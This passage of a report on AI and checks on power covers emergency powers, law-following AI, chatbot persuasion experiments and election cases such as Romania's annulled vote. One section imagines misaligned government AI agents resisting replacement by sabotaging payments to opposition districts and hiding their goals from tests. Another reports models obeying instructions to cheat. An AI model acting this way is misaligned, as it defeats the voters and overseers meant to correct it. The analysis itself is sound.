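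Rozenshtein argues that the crises behind emergency powers used to be rare and temporary, but AI-assisted attacks may be a constant threat. Suppose a foreign state uses AI to attack the power grid, and the president orders monitoring of all network traffic and screening of payments. The attack is over in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues. The United States already has more than 40 continuing national emergencies.

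AI could also allow perfect enforcement. Prosecutors and agencies have had to choose their cases because they could not pursue every violation. An automated system could identify everyone who has overstayed a visa and issue an order against each one. Legislators set harsh penalties assuming that officials would overlook minor offences, so enforcing every rule would make the law more severe than Congress intended.

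Rozenshtein uses "information dominance" to mean that a president could flood public debate with messages. The US constitution does not limit how much the government may say, and AI makes each message cost almost nothing to produce. In an imagined 2027 scandal, a parent worried about crime reads that the congressional investigation threatens police funding, while a law student next door reads that it is a partisan witch hunt.

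In national security, AI adds its own obscurity to official secrecy, a combination the law professor Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box". Rozenshtein imagines a US military system that detects a foreign probe of the electrical grid during the night and finishes a counterattack about three minutes later. The president learns of it at breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it from CNN.

The fifth mechanism gives the president control over how the whole government carries out its work, while the other four extend what a president can do. According to unitary executive theory, all executive authority belongs to the president personally. No president could personally exercise it over nearly 3 million employees, who can delay, misread or quietly ignore instructions. A model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts could check every memo against the president's preferences.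 It could also infer the president's opinion on matters the president has never heard of, such as a particular wetlands permit.

Rozenshtein's real example is from 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency, a body set up to cut federal spending, used a Meta model to classify employees' replies to an email about resignation. A model that sorts replies could probably also look for signs of disloyalty, but the example doesn't show that anyone used it that way. In May 2026, *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) said that AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

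Courts might struggle to check a presidency that acts through AI agents, because they work slowly and need someone to bring a case. Their best tool against unlawful action is the injunction, which orders a stop before the harm is done. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter warn that fast, coordinated AI systems may finish before anybody can ask for one. Victims can then only seek a remedy for harm already done, which is hard to get from the federal government. They may not even know whom to blame, since an AI agent acting online need not reveal that it works for the state. Software built to guard secrets will also not expose wrongdoing, as employees did with the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib.

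US judges also tend to defer to presidents who invoke emergencies or national security. There are exceptions, such as the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling that led President Truman to return the steel mills he had seized, but a court cannot reverse a completed cyberattack in this way.

A different problem arises when no human made the decision. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a prison warden who wants to punish a disrespectful prisoner. The warden forges a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The state in the example is immune from suits, but the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will usually pay the damages. If an AI agent does the same thing as warden, the prisoner cannot sue it, because US civil rights law allows suits only against a "person", which the agent is not. The medical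 staff are not liable either, because the forged note deceived them, so the prisoner has nobody to sue.

A legislature could close this gap by making the state liable for what its AI agents do. Judges can also cancel a decision without identifying who made it, since US law lets them set aside agency actions that are arbitrary or unlawful. If an AI proxy refuses the wetlands permit and nobody can explain why, the lack of an explanation may help the applicant challenge the refusal. The absence of a human decision therefore hinders punishing abuse more than it hinders reversing it.

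Rozenshtein's proposed remedies include emergency declarations that expire after 30 or 60 days unless renewed, and a requirement that Congress approve highly capable systems before agencies use them. A president can veto a bill that enacts either remedy.

### Seizures that nobody directs

Misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from those their developers intended, might also seize power for themselves from inside a government that relies on them. Suppose training has given a ministry's AI agents a strong tendency to avoid replacement, and an opposition party that promises to scrap them is leading in the polls. The agents also handle the money for polling stations, and payments to the districts where the opposition is strongest begin to fail. No person ordered this, so an investigator looking for a conspirator would not find one.

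| Step | A person directs the seizure | Nobody directs it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Someone gives AI systems a loyalty to one leader | Training produces goals that developers did not intend |
| Testing | The systems pass, or the leader prevents the tests | The systems pass because they hide their goals or because the tests miss them |
| Deployment | Officials give the systems control of weapons, payments or records | The same |
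| Seizure | The systems act on the leader's orders | The systems act when they have an opportunity |
| Court order | Too few people remain in place to enforce it | The same |
| Aftermath | Opponents can bargain with the leader, or arrest him | Opponents have no person to bargain with or arrest |

The versions with and without a human plotter share the same middle steps, from deployment to the court order that nobody enforces, but differ in how likely they are to begin. The *International AI Safety Report* lists a propensity to undermine human control among its conditions for loss of control. A plotter would create that propensity deliberately. Without a plotter, it would have to arise by accident in enough systems at once to matter, which is easier to imagine if they are all copies of one model. But the human version requires a person who is willing to commit a grave crime and able to keep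 it hidden.

A leader's use of AI to seize power could turn into a seizure of power by the AI systems themselves. A leader who removes human supervisors to keep a plot secret also removes the people who would notice if the systems stopped obeying. The systems might then keep the leader in office for a while because foreign governments prefer to deal with a person.

The steps overlap, so many of the defences do too. Davidson lists audits of models, protection for whistleblowers and monitoring of how companies and governments use large amounts of computing power. He sees a possible conflict over whether a country should merge its leading AI projects into one. Some people favour a single project for safety reasons, but it would have no rival able to check it.

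### Rival suppliers and the limits of surveillance

Davidson suggests that two rival companies could provide a practical safeguard by training their models separately and inspecting each other's for secret loyalties. An army could then buy from both, using one company's system to control a robot and giving the other's the ability to shut it down, so that a plotter would have to corrupt both systems.

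This arrangement works better against a disloyal company than against a president. The government is the customer, and Davidson thinks a few companies would be in a weak position to refuse if it demanded models without safeguards. The arrangement also gives each supplier a veto over part of the army, which generals may not accept. Davidson also hopes for a wide agreement, reached early among officers, judges and civil servants, that military systems should answer to many people rather than one. A president could still try to change this, but would have to do so in public.

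Other scholars doubt that AI gives rulers as much control as these theories assume. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe an "autocrat's calibration dilemma". Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising an alarm. With a low threshold, it flags many innocent people, and with a high one, it misses real opponents.

The dilemma is severe when real threats are rare. In a hypothetical country of 10 million adults, 1,000 are plotting against the regime. A system that catches 90 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will flag 900 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged is a plotter. If the regime raises the threshold until the system wrongly flags only one innocent person in 10,000, and the system then catches only 40 percent of plotters, the police will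 get a manageable list of about 1,400 names but miss 600 plotters.

People also change their behaviour when they know someone is watching. In China, people have moved from public posts to private chats and used coded language, while local officials manipulate the figures Beijing uses to judge them. The abstract of an earlier study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), describes a related trade-off in which more repression makes people's recorded behaviour less revealing, so an AI trained on those records performs worse.

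Anastasopoulos and Lian expect regimes to swing between tightening and loosening control. Their main example is China's zero-covid policy, which local officials enforced rigidly for almost three years. Crowds protested with blank sheets of paper in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced its broadest relaxation of the rules. The case shows that overreach can force a powerful regime to retreat. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the lockdowns resulted mostly from officials' decisions rather than a prediction system's errors.

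Better models would reduce both kinds of error, but a regime would still have to trade one against the other. False accusations harm a ruler because the friends of the accused protest and the police may tire of arresting harmless people, but this may not always be true. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (October 2026), Lian stresses that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, since a regime's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would agree about today's henchmen, but their argument concerns a regime that has replaced them with AI, which could tolerate 100,000 false accusations much more easily. The limits that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe are therefore strongest while AI does the watching and people make the arrests.

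### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If the danger is that AI systems will obey any order, governments could require systems that refuse some. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in government be "law-following", meaning that developers design them to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out legal ones. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it might get their principal into trouble. Human officials have their own reasons to obey the law, including fear of prison, but AI henchmen have no such fear, so developers have to build the restraint into AI agents.

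Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate each law into code. Current models can read statutes and court rulings directly, which makes the idea more practical. They may not reliably refuse improper orders, however, and researchers have begun to test how they respond. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, objects that alignment research undermines the assumption that developers can build in lasting obedience to law. That obedience could fail, for example, if a model had a secret loyalty.

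Even a reliable system needs some way to decide what is lawful. If it relies on its own reading of the law, it may reach conclusions that no judge would accept and then act on them in thousands of offices. If it defers to the president's lawyers, whose interpretations normally bind the executive branch, a president can have them write a memo declaring an unlawful order legal. A statute could tell the system to ignore those lawyers, but O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that this might unconstitutionally intrude on the president's authority.

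They find it more appealing for the system to predict how a court would rule. But many limits on the executive never come before a court, so the system would have little to base a prediction on. It must also not count a bribed judge or hidden evidence as a reason to expect a favourable ruling. Davidson suggests that the system predict what Supreme Court judges would decide if they acted in good faith, so that a court that joined a coup could not make the coup lawful.

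Courts would gain power too. If one district judge's ruling changed the behaviour of every government AI agent in the country, that judge's mistakes would spread at once, and people would have a strong motive to pressure the judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of judges drawn at random from around the country should hear such disputes first.

Strict obedience to the law also has drawbacks. The *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), warn that automatic compliance could cause rules to be applied more strictly than legislators ever expected. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal breakaway from Britain. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of the proposal might make too much hard to change.

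Much backsliding is legal, which is a further difficulty for law-following AI. A law-following system should have refused to help Fujimori suspend Peru's constitution, but it would probably have helped implement the constitutional changes Turkey's voters approved in 2010. After that, a system that predicts court rulings would follow the judges the president had named. Davidson's good-faith test might let it disregard them, but then the system, or whoever trained it, would be deciding which judges to follow.

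## Experiments on voters, officials, judges and AI models

Many steps in these theories depend on how people and AI models behave. A partisan chatbot can affect an election only if voters respond to it, and a plot that replaces officials with AI works only if the AI obeys orders that officials would refuse. Researchers can test such steps one at a time by randomly assigning people or models to different conditions and comparing the results. They have studied persuasion far more than anything else, so the experimental evidence is strongest on voters and much more limited on officials and judges.

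### How far chatbots shift opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average across the experimental conditions, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that a model combining every persuasive feature would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

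Models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of facts. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for those told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Model size mattered less. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training by OpenAI were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies from a small model that anyone can download. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A small group of propagandists may therefore not need the best models.

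About 81 percent of the models' claims were more accurate than not, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have been what convinced people, because a model that researchers told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told to use real facts.

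In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. These conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The shift on the ballot measure was 10 points or more, perhaps because few people had firm opinions about it. In all three countries, models arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims.

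Campaigns hold a lot of data about voters, and a model given that data might persuade them better. The study most often cited for this is Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In 600 short debates on topics such as school uniforms, 900 participants argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants who faced GPT-4 with this data had 81.2 percent higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than those who faced a person without it.

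Excluding ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Later accounts often misreport this result. Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are*, for instance, reported that the AI was 64.4 percent more persuasive than human opponents. The average gap was about a third of a point on the five-point scale that participants used.

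The study also does not show that the personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues first reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without it. The *Author Correction* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) traces that claim to a calculation error, and the corrected difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.07). With 50 debates in each condition, the study was probably too small to settle the question. In the far larger British experiments, personalisation added only 0.4 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. There is therefore good evidence that chatbots persuade people, but much less evidence that they do so by exploiting what they know about each voter.

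If chatbots persuaded people no better than human campaigners do, they would change little except the cost. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. The debaters did slightly better after coaching with the AI that had beaten them, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write about 50 words at a time and wait a minute and a half before replying.

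The advantage therefore seems to come from volume. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed version. Propagandists once needed many accomplices to write and canvass for them, and any of these people could quit or talk to a journalist. An AI system can now do that work better than the experts in these experiments, at least in text.

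### From a changed answer to a changed vote

Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election took place that day, because a three-point shift on a 100-point scale may not change someone's vote. A Trump supporter who moves from 90 to 87 still votes for Trump, while someone who moves from 51 to 48 may switch. After a conversation with the pro-Harris model, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points. The pro-Trump model raised Trump's share by 1.4 points. In Canada, the increases were larger, at 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre.

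Even larger differences, of 8 to 10 points, appeared between Canadians who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot and those who talked to the pro-Poilievre one. These differences combine the effects of two opposing chatbots, so they overstate what one campaign would gain by using a chatbot when its rival has none.

All these figures come from survey answers, often given minutes after the conversation. Because ballots are secret, researchers cannot check how anyone voted. Participants had also volunteered and knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

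To measure a real political act, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge British adults to sign one of eight genuine petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Signing meant going to a separate website and giving a name and email address. Across two studies with 14,779 people, a persuasive conversation made participants 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than a conversation about a neutral topic.

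Across 15 combinations of model and instruction, the correlation between how much the conversations changed opinions and how many signatures they produced was close to zero. Supplying facts about the issue, one of the best ways to change minds, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The models changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but got signatures mostly from people who already supported it. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to get its supporters to the polls than by trying to convert opponents. The opinion shifts in the other experiments are therefore also a poor guide to behaviour, and may understate AI's effect on what people do as easily as overstate it.

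But signing a petition takes less effort than voting. In the United States, Lin and colleagues found that when a model argued for a candidate, that candidate's supporters raised their stated likelihood of voting by a little over 2 points. In Canada, they found no significant overall effect. Chatbots that only give information may have even less effect. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot that answered questions about ballot measures and found no clear effect on self-reported turnout or on which way people voted.

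The effects of persuasion also fade. In a follow-up with the same participants 5 to 10 months after the contest with debaters, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A chatbot campaign in the spring would therefore have little effect on an autumn election unless people kept talking to the chatbot.

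Whether a campaign's chatbot could change an election result also depends on how many voters it reaches, how close the race is and whether the rival has a similar chatbot. In a hypothetical election with a million voters, suppose a campaign gets 20,000 of them to talk with its chatbot for ten minutes in the last week. If 2 percent of those switch from the rival candidate, the campaign gains 400 votes and the margin changes by 800. That would reverse a result decided by 500 votes but not one decided by 10,000. If the chatbot reached 300,000 voters and the same share switched, the margin would change by 12,000. A rival with an equally good chatbot and equal reach could cancel most of the gain.

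The result depends heavily on how many voters a chatbot reaches, which the experiments cannot measure because they pay people to take part. Vargiu and Nai estimate that ordinary political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, but advertisements reach people who never asked for them. Studies of real campaigns would have to measure how many voters would choose to spend ten minutes arguing with a party's chatbot.

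Persuasion also may not damage an election. Voters who change their minds after hearing good arguments are using their check on power as intended. The harm would come from unequal access to persuasive AI or from false arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could barely tell when a persuader, human or AI, was making inaccurate claims. They also note that giving all campaigns equal access would not remove the power of the companies that build the models, since a developer could decide which positions its model will argue for. Where laws regulate only campaigns, a developer that did this quietly would influence an election without breaking any rule a court could enforce.

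### Calling a true report fake

Voters can punish a politician for a scandal only if they are willing to act on evidence of it. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a politician gets by dismissing true evidence as fake. In 2017, for example, the Spanish foreign minister Alfonso Dastis called images of police violence in Catalonia fake, although experts had confirmed they were real.

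*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the tactic of dismissing true reports as fake in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of four real scandals involving US politicians, followed by a response that the researchers attributed to the politician. Some responses emphasised that nobody can know what is true any more. Others blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters' loyalty.

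Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician among voters of different parties. They worked better than apologising or saying nothing, and at least as well as a simple denial that didn't mention fakes. But they mostly failed when participants had seen the scandal on video. A false denial helped against video in only one study, where the appeal to loyalty worked.

The experiments support the claim that voters punish wrongdoing less after a false denial. They are weaker evidence about AI's effect, because the denials worked against written reports, which people could call fake long before language models existed, and mostly failed against video, where the existence of deepfakes ought to help a liar most. Convincing fake video has become much easier to make since the study appeared in February 2024, so false denials may now work better against video, though researchers would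 have to repeat the experiments to find out.

It is also uncertain how the tactic works. Schiff and colleagues expected false denials to make people doubt the scandal and trust the media less. The results on belief were mixed, and trust in the media generally did not fall. Some participants may have wanted an excuse to keep supporting their politician more than a reason to doubt the report. If so, better methods of authenticating recordings would help less than hoped, although a further experiment found that fact-checking can remove the support a politician gains by lying.

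These findings do not apply directly to courts, because a judge can order a forensic examination and question the person who made a recording, while a survey participant has only a report and a denial. The tactic can still matter outside elections. Schiff and colleagues say that an unsuccessful coup in Gabon was partly spurred by claims that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake. This is their account of one case, and their experiments did not test it.

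### Chatbots as election guides

Many voters now ask chatbots about elections with no campaign involved. Several groups tested the answers before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In August, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, published *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* Co-author Lawrence Norden discussed it in Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The major chatbots rejected false claims about elections, according to AInauten's *Chatbots argue against election conspiracy theories, then willingly illustrate them*. But image generators from the same companies produced fake evidence on request that could make those claims look credible.

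The two results concern different users. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a rumour is true will probably get a good answer, but someone who wants to spread the rumour can ask the same company's image generator for a picture to go with it. The voter may then see the picture on social media and never ask a chatbot about it.

Other tests support the finding on text. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation, found that no model affirmed misleading election claims more than 4 percent of the time, even when questions were written to mislead it. Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22 percent of the misleading claims, and Google's Gemini to 18 percent. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers from the rating company NewsGuard helped write 30 questions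 based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but some of the AI summaries that appear above search results warranted more caution.

Chatbots did much worse in a May 2026 test by the company Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 percent of their answers on elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This is consistent with the other tests, because rejecting a well-known falsehood is easier than getting every detail right. A chatbot can correctly say that nobody rigged the voting machines and then give the wrong registration deadline, which may harm a person trying to vote more than a false claim about the machines would.

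These tests measure models' answers, not what voters do afterwards. A wrong registration deadline keeps someone from voting only if they believe it, don't check elsewhere and would otherwise have registered in time.

### Officials, judges and machines that obey

A common fear is that the people who operate horizontal checks will accept whatever software tells them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. They gave participants advice on a decision and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants were more likely to follow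 advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants. They showed no special deference to the algorithm either, and no preference for advice that matched stereotypes. This may partly be because the experiment took place shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which an algorithm had discriminated against families, and the scandal had probably made officials more wary. The experiments also asked for single decisions in hypothetical cases, whereas a real caseworker may have to get through dozens of files a day and explain a decision to a manager only when it departs from the software's advice.

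People who defer to AI only as much as they defer to human experts may still defer too much. An election clerk who trusts a faulty AI-generated list of dead voters as much as she would trust a careful colleague will still remove living voters from the rolls.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested a more direct use of AI, in which the model decides the case. The study gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes trial that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. It varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, much as law students had in the same experiment, and changing its instructions did not make it behave like the judges.

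Whether this counts against the model depends on what one wants from a court. A judge who ignores sympathy and follows precedent is harder to manipulate with a moving story, but also slower to notice when a rule produces an injustice. The result is also a problem for the proposal that law-following AI should predict how a court would rule, because a model that reasons more formally than real judges might predict them badly. However, predicting a judge is a different task from acting as one, and today's models are far more capable than GPT-4o. The experiment also used only one fictional appeal, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about judging.

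*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments closest to Forethought's argument about accomplices. Participants could earn more by misreporting the roll of a die. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but more than 84 percent cheated to some degree when they could hand the reporting to a machine by setting a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. People seem more willing to cheat when they don't have to spell out the cheating.

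The researchers then found that language models were far more likely than human agents to obey an instruction to cheat fully. Explicitly forbidding cheating in the particular task reduced the models' obedience to that instruction but usually did not end it.

The die-roll results are evidence that replacing people with AI can make dishonest instructions less likely to be refused. But only small sums were at stake, and a model that will misreport a die roll may still refuse to help cancel an election, since developers train models much harder against flagrant abuses than against petty ones. A model might also comply with a serious abuse, because an order that would shock a soldier can reach an AI agent as a series of routine administrative tasks, such as moving a budget line or delaying a delivery of ballot papers, none of which looks worse than misreporting a die roll.

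### Single links and whole chains

Experiments have now shown several of these links. A conversation with AI can change people's political opinions, how they say they will vote and whether they sign petitions. Falsely claiming that a written report is fake can protect a politician from voters' anger over it. Language models will also carry out some dishonest orders that people refuse. The Dutch experiments did not show that algorithmic advice makes officials uncritical, so evidence for that link has to come from real offices. There are still only arguments for the links from persuasion to a changed election result, from obedient software to a defied court, and from a defied court to a cancelled election.

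No experiment tests a whole chain of events from an AI failure to weaker checks on power, because the later steps happen to institutions. To learn whether persuasive AI lets governments escape removal, researchers would have to randomly assign it to dozens of national elections, then wait to see which winners packed their courts. No electorate would consent to that, and even dozens of elections might be too few to detect the effect.

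An analyst also cannot estimate the effect of the whole chain of events by multiplying results from separate experiments, because the participants in each experiment have not experienced the earlier steps. The Americans who forgave a politician for a scandal reported in text had not spent the previous month seeing forged videos. Such a month might make them believe any denial, or distrust the politician too. Opponents, journalists and election offices would also respond, and the experiments do not include their responses.

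## What AI has done in elections so far

Real elections include the responses that experiments leave out, but they have no control group, so it is much easier to find out that someone used AI than to determine its effect. A forged recording may not reach many voters, or may reach them without changing their votes. Even if it does change votes, it does not necessarily damage the election as an institution.

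### The New Hampshire robocalls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state received a phone call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. It urged them to save their vote for November, although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the recording from a New Orleans magician, who said cloning the voice took less than 20 minutes. The caller ID showed the number of a former state Democratic chair who was campaigning for Biden.

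The state's attorney general estimated that 5,000 to 25,000 calls were made. Nobody has measured how many people stayed home because of them. Biden won by about 55,000 votes as a write-in candidate, so the calls did not come close to changing the winner.

On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law that restricts automated calls. In August the company that had transmitted the calls agreed to pay $1 million. In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for faking the caller ID, which was already illegal regardless of how the voice was made.

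New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls but described them as a warning about AI, and the defence argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it. A jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025, and he told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC's fine.

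The calls did no visible damage to the election. Investigators could trace them because phone companies keep records, but those records would be much less useful for tracing an anonymous recording shared on an encrypted messaging app.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election is the most serious case, because a court cancelled it. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round on 24 November with about 23 percent of the vote. He had polled in single digits for most of the campaign and declared no campaign spending. Elena Lasconi came second, some 2,700 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. On 6 December, with the run-off two days away and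 Romanians abroad already voting, the court annulled the entire election.

The notes contained detailed claims about TikTok. About 25,000 accounts promoting Georgescu became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 but had hardly posted until then. One user reportedly paid $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu. Intermediaries also recruited influencers to post videos with shared hashtags, without marking them as political advertising. The intelligence services thought the methods resembled those of a foreign state and described Romania as a target of Russian interference. However, the notes offered little public proof that Russia had run this campaign. Later in December, the investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the funding of one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, then in government.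 The party denied intending to help Georgescu.

The evidence for coordinated promotion was therefore fairly strong, though it was less clear who had organised it. The evidence about AI was much thinner. The court's ruling objected to undeclared funding and to the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", but the notes contained nothing about AI-made content as detailed as their information on accounts and payments. TikTok's recommendation system, which chooses the videos each user sees, is itself a form of AI, and coordinated accounts can exploit it by making a video look popular. Exploiting it in this way is very different from forging a recording or using a chatbot to argue with voters, but people who cite Romania as an election overturned because of AI often fail to make the distinction.

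No one knows how many votes the promotion changed, either. TikTok could have caused Georgescu's late rise, but so could anger at the governing parties, and polls may have missed some of his supporters. The number matters because moving 3,000 votes could have changed who came second, while Georgescu would have had to lose roughly 350,000 to miss the run-off.

### What it costs to cancel a vote

In January 2025, the Venice Commission published an urgent report on when constitutional courts may cancel elections. The report set out general standards and did not judge the facts of the Romanian case, but the court's ruling seems to conflict with several of those standards. The Commission said courts should annul an election only in exceptional circumstances, when violations may have affected the result, and should identify the violations and the evidence. It also said that classified intelligence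 should not be the only basis for such a decision, because outsiders cannot verify it, and that the parties should have a chance to respond. The Romanian court had acted on its own initiative and without hearing the candidates. The intelligence notes were public by then, but the material behind them was not.

Romania voted again in May 2025. The electoral bureau had rejected Georgescu's new candidacy in March, and the Constitutional Court upheld the decision. George Simion, another nationalist, won the first round with 41 percent, but Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won the run-off with 53.6 percent. Turnout was almost 65 percent, compared with about 53 percent in the cancelled first round. Simion then asked the court to annul this election too, alleging foreign interference, and the judges unanimously refused.

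Losers accept an election result partly because everyone knew the rules beforehand and the count was honest, and annulment puts that acceptance at risk. More than nine million Romanians, over two million of whom had chosen Georgescu, lost their votes because of what other people had done online. President Iohannis, whose term should have ended in December, stayed in office until he resigned in February. Voters who already suspected that the establishment would never let an outsider win had new reason to think so, even if every judge acted in good faith.

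The court would also have taken a risk by doing nothing. Proving that manipulation decided an election can take far longer than the time between two rounds. Romanian prosecutors presented a fuller case about Russian interference only in September 2025. By then, a president who had won through manipulation could have been in office for nine months and started appointing officials. Courts that demand conclusive proof will usually act too late to help, but accepting much less gives every losing candidate a reason to allege interference, as Simion did.

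Enforcing the rules on undeclared spending and unlabelled advertising during the campaign would cost less legitimacy, since it leaves the ballots alone.

Romania shows that online manipulation, or at least a credible allegation of it, can lead a court to cancel a national election. This is evidence about AI failures only by analogy, because paid influencers and coordinated accounts carried out the documented manipulation. The turnout and the orderly change of president suggest that Romania's elections survived, though neither measures what Georgescu's voters now think of the court.

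### Covert operations and ordinary lies in 2024

By May 2024, foreign governments and their contractors had started using language models, mostly to do work they already did more cheaply. That month, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and found no sign that using its models had meaningfully increased their audience. In August it banned ChatGPT accounts used by an Iranian operation that wrote articles and comments about the US election while posing as both progressives and conservatives. Most of the operation's social media posts that OpenAI identified received few or no likes, shares or comments.

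AI saves such operations the cost of hiring writers, but they still have to attract readers. OpenAI's evidence is limited because the company sees only activity on its own service and can report only the operations it catches. It would miss an operation that ran a downloaded model on its own computers.

Some of the more successful deceptions in 2024 needed no AI. In October, a video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots cast for Donald Trump. US intelligence agencies attributed it to Russian operatives, who seem to have staged it with an actor. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact found that many viral pieces of election misinformation that year were "cheap fakes", genuine material edited deceptively without AI. It also judged that Trump's repeated false claim about noncitizens voting had been effective, since more than half of Americans said in October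 that they were worried about noncitizens voting.

Politicians also used the existence of AI as an excuse. Trump falsely claimed that a montage of his gaffes was AI-generated, and said the same of an image of a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters. These are real-world attempts to benefit from the liar's dividend that Schiff and colleagues tested in experiments, but PolitiFact's examples don't show how many voters believed his claims.

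### The 2026 midterms

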